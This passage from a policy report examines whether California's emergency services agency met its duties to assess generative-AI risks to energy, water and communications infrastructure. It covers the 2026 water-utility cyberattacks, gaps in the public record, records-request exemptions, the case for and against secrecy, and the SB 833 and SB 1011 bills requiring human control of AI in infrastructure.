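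Cal OES could produce a useful GenAI assessment without examining every water system. It could study the largest utilities and a sample of small ones, or look for equipment and suppliers that many utilities share. Attacks on water utilities in 2026 suggest that the second approach would be worthwhile.

In April 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency and other federal agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting operational technology at water and wastewater systems, sometimes disrupting it (EPA, 2026). A larger wave of attacks began in late July. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, some of which degraded water operations (Water Technology, *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning*, 2026). The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. Some utilities told customers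 to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). The wave included the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, including one in Plymouth (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). When the National Rural Water Association published *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, investigators had not established who was responsible, though the timing coincided with growing Iranian-affiliated activity.

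The FBI noticed that several victims had similar network configurations from outside suppliers, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026). One supplier's insecure design can therefore expose many utilities at once. Analysts could also learn about many small systems by examining a few common designs, which would make the assessment more manageable than one would expect from the figure of 8,205.

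Federal agencies warned that attackers were using internet scanning services and "AI-assisted scripts" to find and target vulnerable Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*. It is unclear how much the AI helped, because scanning services can find exposed equipment without it. But if AI reduces the work needed to find and attack each utility, California's thousands of small utilities become more attractive targets.

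In June 2026, an Iran-linked group claimed to have hacked Cal Water, a California utility with nearly 500,000 customer connections. The company reported no disruption to service, according to ABC30's *Iran-linked group claims it hacked CA water utility serving the Central Valley* (2026). The group said it had taken and released customers' billing information, according to Adams's *Cal Water investigates alleged hacker breach affecting Chico customer data* (2026). Stealing billing records is much less dangerous than taking control of pumps or chemical treatment, and the claim is not evidence that the group could control either.

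*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that by August, support was growing for giving water utilities more money and stricter oversight. Finishing the water assessment could help California decide which utilities need that money most.

Cal OES would have fewer organizations to consult in communications than in water, because a few large private carriers run much of the network. But federal regulators oversee much of the sector, which limits what the state can require of the carriers. Newsom put communications second, so a delay to the water assessment could also delay the work on communications.

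## What has been made public, and how to judge whether the duties were met

Newsom's order, his 2024 signing message and SB 896 call for nine outputs, counting the annual summaries for 2025 and 2026 separately. The state has published none of them. Officials have publicly described work on one, the energy analysis, but have not said that it is finished.

One of those descriptions came from a joint legislative hearing in early August 2024, five months after the deadline. In CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, Assemblymember Freddie Rodriguez described Cal-CSIC as still conducting the analysis, with plans for a similar strategy for other infrastructure. His wording is close to the order's, so he may have been describing the assignment rather than its progress. Cal OES's chief information officer spoke later in the hearing, but his opening statement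 was about the agency's own use of AI.

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Cal OES division that contains Cal-CSIC and STAC, testified to two Assembly committees on 10 August 2026. The committees had sent him questions on subjects that included AI threats to critical infrastructure. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he discussed Cal-Secure 2.0, SB 53, the AB 979 playbook (still in development) and outreach to water districts. He did not mention the energy analysis, the two later assessments or SB 896, and no legislator asked him about them. The California Governor's Office announced the AI Cyber Defense Program that day and also left the risk analyses out of its list of earlier steps.

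In the table, "documented" means the output itself, or an official record of its delivery, is public. "Stated by officials" means an official has publicly said the work was done or under way.

| Output | Due | Best public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy analysis | March 2024 | Rodriguez and Newsom described work on it in August and September 2024 | Stated by officials as under way; completion not found |
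| Strategy for other sectors | March 2024, on a natural reading of the order | Rodriguez mentioned plans for it in August 2024 | Not found |
| Classified briefing | After the energy analysis; no date | None | Not found |
| Public recommendations | No date | None on the state's lists of GenAI documents | Not found |
| Updates | No date | Cal OES expected more GenAI analysis but announced no update | Not found |
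| Water assessment | "In the coming year" after 29 September 2024 | Newsom's instruction; Snow described general cybersecurity outreach in August 2026 | Not found |
| Communications assessment | "Shortly" after water | Newsom's instruction | Not found |
| Annual summary, 2025 | During 2025 | None on Cal OES's list of reports | Not found |
| Annual summary, 2026 | By the end of 2026 | None on Cal OES's list, which had no 2026 entries in late August | Not found, but not yet overdue |

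### How to read the missing evidence

The lack of evidence for a classified briefing shows almost nothing, because the briefing could have been a single conversation and the order did not tell anyone to announce it. Public recommendations serve no purpose if the public can't find them, so the lack of evidence for them means the agencies have almost certainly not published any. The words "where appropriate" in the order may excuse them.

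The state published other work under the order. Its guidelines for buying and using GenAI came out in March 2024, the month the energy analysis was due, according to the California Government Operations Agency. The State of California's *Reports* page on GenAI has five documents, the latest from July 2025, and one of them is an executive summary. Since the state was willing to publish its GenAI work, sometimes in shortened form, the missing energy analysis is more likely to be secret or unfinished than overlooked by whoever runs the website.

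The annual summaries are harder to judge. On 23 August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page listed nine reports for 2025. They included Cal-CSIC's spending report and a report on cybersecurity in schools, but nothing on GenAI and infrastructure. Since Cal OES posts other cybersecurity reports there, the lack of a summary for 2025 is some evidence that it didn't send one that year. The lack of one for 2026 is much weaker evidence, because the page listed no reports for that year.

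Cal OES could also have sent a summary without posting it, so the Legislature's own records are better places to check. Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 9795* requires a state agency that submits a report to send a summary to each member of the house concerned. The clerk or secretary records the report's arrival in the house journal, and the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office, publishes a list of reports received. Counsel Stack's *GOV Code § 10242.5* (2026) requires the same office to keep a list of reports that agencies owe. A summary filed in the usual way should therefore appear in the journals and the list of reports received, even if Cal OES never put it online.

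If the summary is missing there too, that would not be unusual. Government Technology's *Most Reports Ordered by Legislature Go Missing* cites a CalMatters count of 867 reports due in a little over 11 months of one year. Agencies had not filed 84 percent of them, and about half of the 138 they did file were late. A missing summary would suggest that Cal OES broke the reporting rule, but not that it had done no analysis. SB 896 sets no date within the year for the summary, whereas Cal-CSIC's spending reports have fixed deadlines, such as 31 December 2025 for the 2023–24 report, according to Counsel Stack.

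Legislative staff would have had good reason to use a summary of the analysis if they had one. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) reviewed AI use in California's infrastructure, including the power grid. It described the duty in SB 896 but cited no findings from the analysis. In May 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) stated that it was unclear whether the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) knew which AI models all the utilities used. An energy analysis that covered failures of utilities' own AI would have needed that information. Cal OES may have collected it and kept it confidential, but it evidently had not reached the people writing bills on the subject.

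Some legislators may know more from private briefings. At the August 2026 hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin advised colleagues to ask Cal OES to brief them in their offices. The public cannot use such briefings to check whether Cal OES met its duties.

### What a records request could obtain

Anyone can ask Cal OES for documents under the California Public Records Act, but several exemptions protect security information. The California Department of Technology marks completed GenAI risk forms as exempt under section 7929.210(a) of the Government Code. That section covers information security records whose release would expose weaknesses in a public agency's computer systems or make an attack on them more likely, so it fits records about a city-owned utility's systems better than records about a private power company's.

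Another exemption in the act covers critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give Cal OES, including the companies' identities. This probably protects much of the energy analysis, since Newsom described power providers sharing threats and security strategies, and SB 896 does not let Cal OES compel them to share this information. An agency can also withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. SB 833 repeated that test in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved.

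A request for the whole energy analysis would therefore probably fail, or produce a document with most of the useful parts blacked out. But the act requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from exempt material. A narrower request would have a better chance if it asked only for the date Cal OES finished the analysis and for any annual summary and its cover letter. The date would not help an attacker, and a "high-level" summary written for the Legislature should contain few technical secrets.

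If Cal OES refused a request because it was withholding a finished analysis, the requester would know that one existed. If it said it had no such record, that would be much stronger evidence that none existed than not finding one on a website. Few people may have thought to ask, because the television station KEYT and the state's own 2023 report both described the whole analysis as classified, although the order does not.

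### The arguments over secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a good analysis would save attackers research. At the August 2026 hearing, Nate Gleason, who leads infrastructure security work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warned that attackers can do more damage if they understand how a system works. He said much of the information is already public and AI makes it far easier to assemble into a plan. If the state published a ranking of the weakest substations, attackers wouldn't even need to assemble that information themselves.

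The weaknesses can also last a long time. Gleason explained that updating operational technology might mean shutting off part of the grid or visiting every substation in person. A utility may therefore have to leave a known flaw unfixed until it can schedule an outage, whereas an office can repair its mail server soon after someone publishes a flaw.

Industry groups led by TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 833's original reporting rules on different grounds, arguing that the state might not be able to protect the confidential information it collected from hackers. This is a reason to collect less information and guard it well, but a weak argument for secrecy, because hackers also have reason to steal from a confidential archive.

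Disclosure would first of all help the people who decide on budgets and laws. Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained at the hearing that legislators learn about problems only after an incident. He asked the AI companies what they needed from him. Public recommendations could have helped answer that question.

The hearing also produced conflicting accounts of whether AI was used in the July attacks on water systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the AI developer Anthropic, said AI was not known to have been used. Later, Gleason cited an industry report that the attackers had used frontier models to study control systems, write attack code and plan how to cause the most damage. Nobody resolved the contradiction. An unclassified state assessment could have set out which attacks the evidence linked to AI and how strong that evidence was.

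Small utilities need advice more than they need the full analysis. Guru said the attackers had reached equipment directly exposed to the internet, and that the remedies were basic, such as firewalls and passwords. Cal OES can tell thousands of water systems to make those changes without naming any that have failed to. It can also safely recommend "virtual patching" in public, which Gleason supported for equipment that utilities can't update quickly. In virtual patching, a firewall blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw while the flaw remains.

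Outside scrutiny can also improve the analysis. GAO's review exposed the main flaw in the federal assessments, but nobody outside the government can find a similar one in California's. Such scrutiny doesn't require full publication. GAO was able to examine the federal assessments and publish its criticisms without revealing the vulnerabilities the assessments described, and California's State Auditor could review Cal OES's work in a similar way.

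Newsom's order already offered a sensible compromise, which was to publish recommendations without classified information. Other public documents suggest this is practical. GAO published the methods, gaps and protective measures in 17 federal assessments. Livermore's 2024 study for the US Department of Energy covered the risks and benefits of AI, and Gleason described its four categories of risk in open session. These were similar to CISA's three, plus attacks on the AI supply chain. Cal-CSIC's own outreach plan for water discussed why small systems were vulnerable without explaining how to break into one.

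Security is a good reason to withhold network layouts, workable attack plans and the names of weak facilities, but it does not explain why Cal OES has not published completion dates, a list of sectors covered, an outline of its method or general advice on testing and human control.

### Human control in SB 833 and SB 1011

Newsom specifically wanted the public recommendations to address human control. With none published, Senator Jerry McNerney tried twice to require human control by law, first for state agencies and then for energy utilities.

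He introduced SB 833 in February 2025. In its final form, the bill would have applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. From July 2026, a person would have had to monitor each system in real time and approve any action before the system carried it out. If this would substantially disrupt the system, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. Some exception was necessary, because a system that reacts to a fault in a fraction of a second cannot wait for an employee to approve each step. But the agency's own staff would have decided when to use the exception.

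The bill would also have required annual training and an annual assessment of each system's risks, including any that could cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage. Agencies would have sent summaries to CDT. An earlier version would have timed these assessments to coincide with any risk analysis an agency had to perform under SB 896.

That version also required reports to Cal OES when AI contributed to deaths, serious injuries, major disruptions or certain other failures in critical infrastructure. Reports of an ongoing urgent threat were due within four hours, and Cal OES could have published information about the incidents. McNerney removed the reporting rules in July 2025, partly because of concerns about conflicts with other bills. The change appeared to satisfy the industry opponents' main objection, but it also removed a possible source of evidence on AI failures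 for Cal OES's risk analysis.

SB 833 would have left out much of the power system, because private utilities are not state agencies. Committee staff discussed the California Independent System Operator, which runs the high-voltage grid and was preparing to use AI to manage outages. The operator is a nonprofit corporation, so the bill may not have covered it either.

Staff also doubted that agencies could reliably identify their own risky systems. All 198 state bodies that responded to a CDT survey reported having no "high-risk" automated decision systems, which the committee found hard to reconcile with the wide use of AI in infrastructure. But the survey's definition covered decisions that affect people's legal rights or their access to things like housing and credit, so an agency could honestly leave out a system that controls pumps.

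The bill could have cost tens of millions of dollars a year across all agencies, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025). CDT expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. Cal OES expected to spend $4.6 million and then $2.6 million a year, including the cost of six staff.

Cost is the most likely reason the bill failed, since hardly anyone openly opposed it after the reporting rules were removed. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 and the Assembly privacy committee approved it 15 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file in August 2025 and held it there on 13 August 2026, so it could not pass in that two-year session.

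By then McNerney had tried again with SB 1011, which he introduced in February 2026 after SB 833 stalled (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The new bill covered private electricity and gas companies, which SB 833 had not. It would have required the CPUC to adopt standards by January 2028 for how those companies use AI. Companies would have had to disclose which models they used and how, file plans showing that they met the standards, and keep enough staff for meaningful human review. The CPUC could have banned a model that would make service less safe, affordable or reliable. City-owned electric utilities and local power-buying agencies would have had to adopt policies consistent with the standards.

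The crossed-out text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* shows that the April version set specific conditions for human control. Reviewers needed relevant expertise, enough time and data to judge the AI's output, and the authority to reject it without being penalized. The company could not set performance targets that made rejection impractical. These conditions matter because an employee who has a few seconds to approve each recommendation and is punished for delays has little real control.

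In May 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee replaced them with a general instruction for the CPUC to set its own requirements for human review of AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to materially affect operations. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the added flexibility could reduce state costs, and puts the remaining cost in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which utility customers would have paid. This was far less than the estimate for SB 833, partly because SB 1011 left utilities to pay for their own compliance.

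Labor unions sponsored SB 1011, which was also meant to protect utility workers from displacement. Opponents included San Diego Gas & Electric, Southern California Gas and several public power groups. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill defined AI so broadly that it would cover control systems utilities had used for decades. This objection was reasonable for the disclosure rules, which applied to every AI model, but weaker for the rules on human review, because the CPUC could have limited the strictest of them to dangerous uses. For example, a tool that searches documents at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant needs less supervision than one that can switch equipment off.

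SB 1011 passed three Senate committees but never got a floor vote. McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011*, and it went no further before the session ended. Newsom signed another McNerney bill, SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Those assessments cover AI systems themselves, whereas SB 1011 would have regulated what a utility lets them do.
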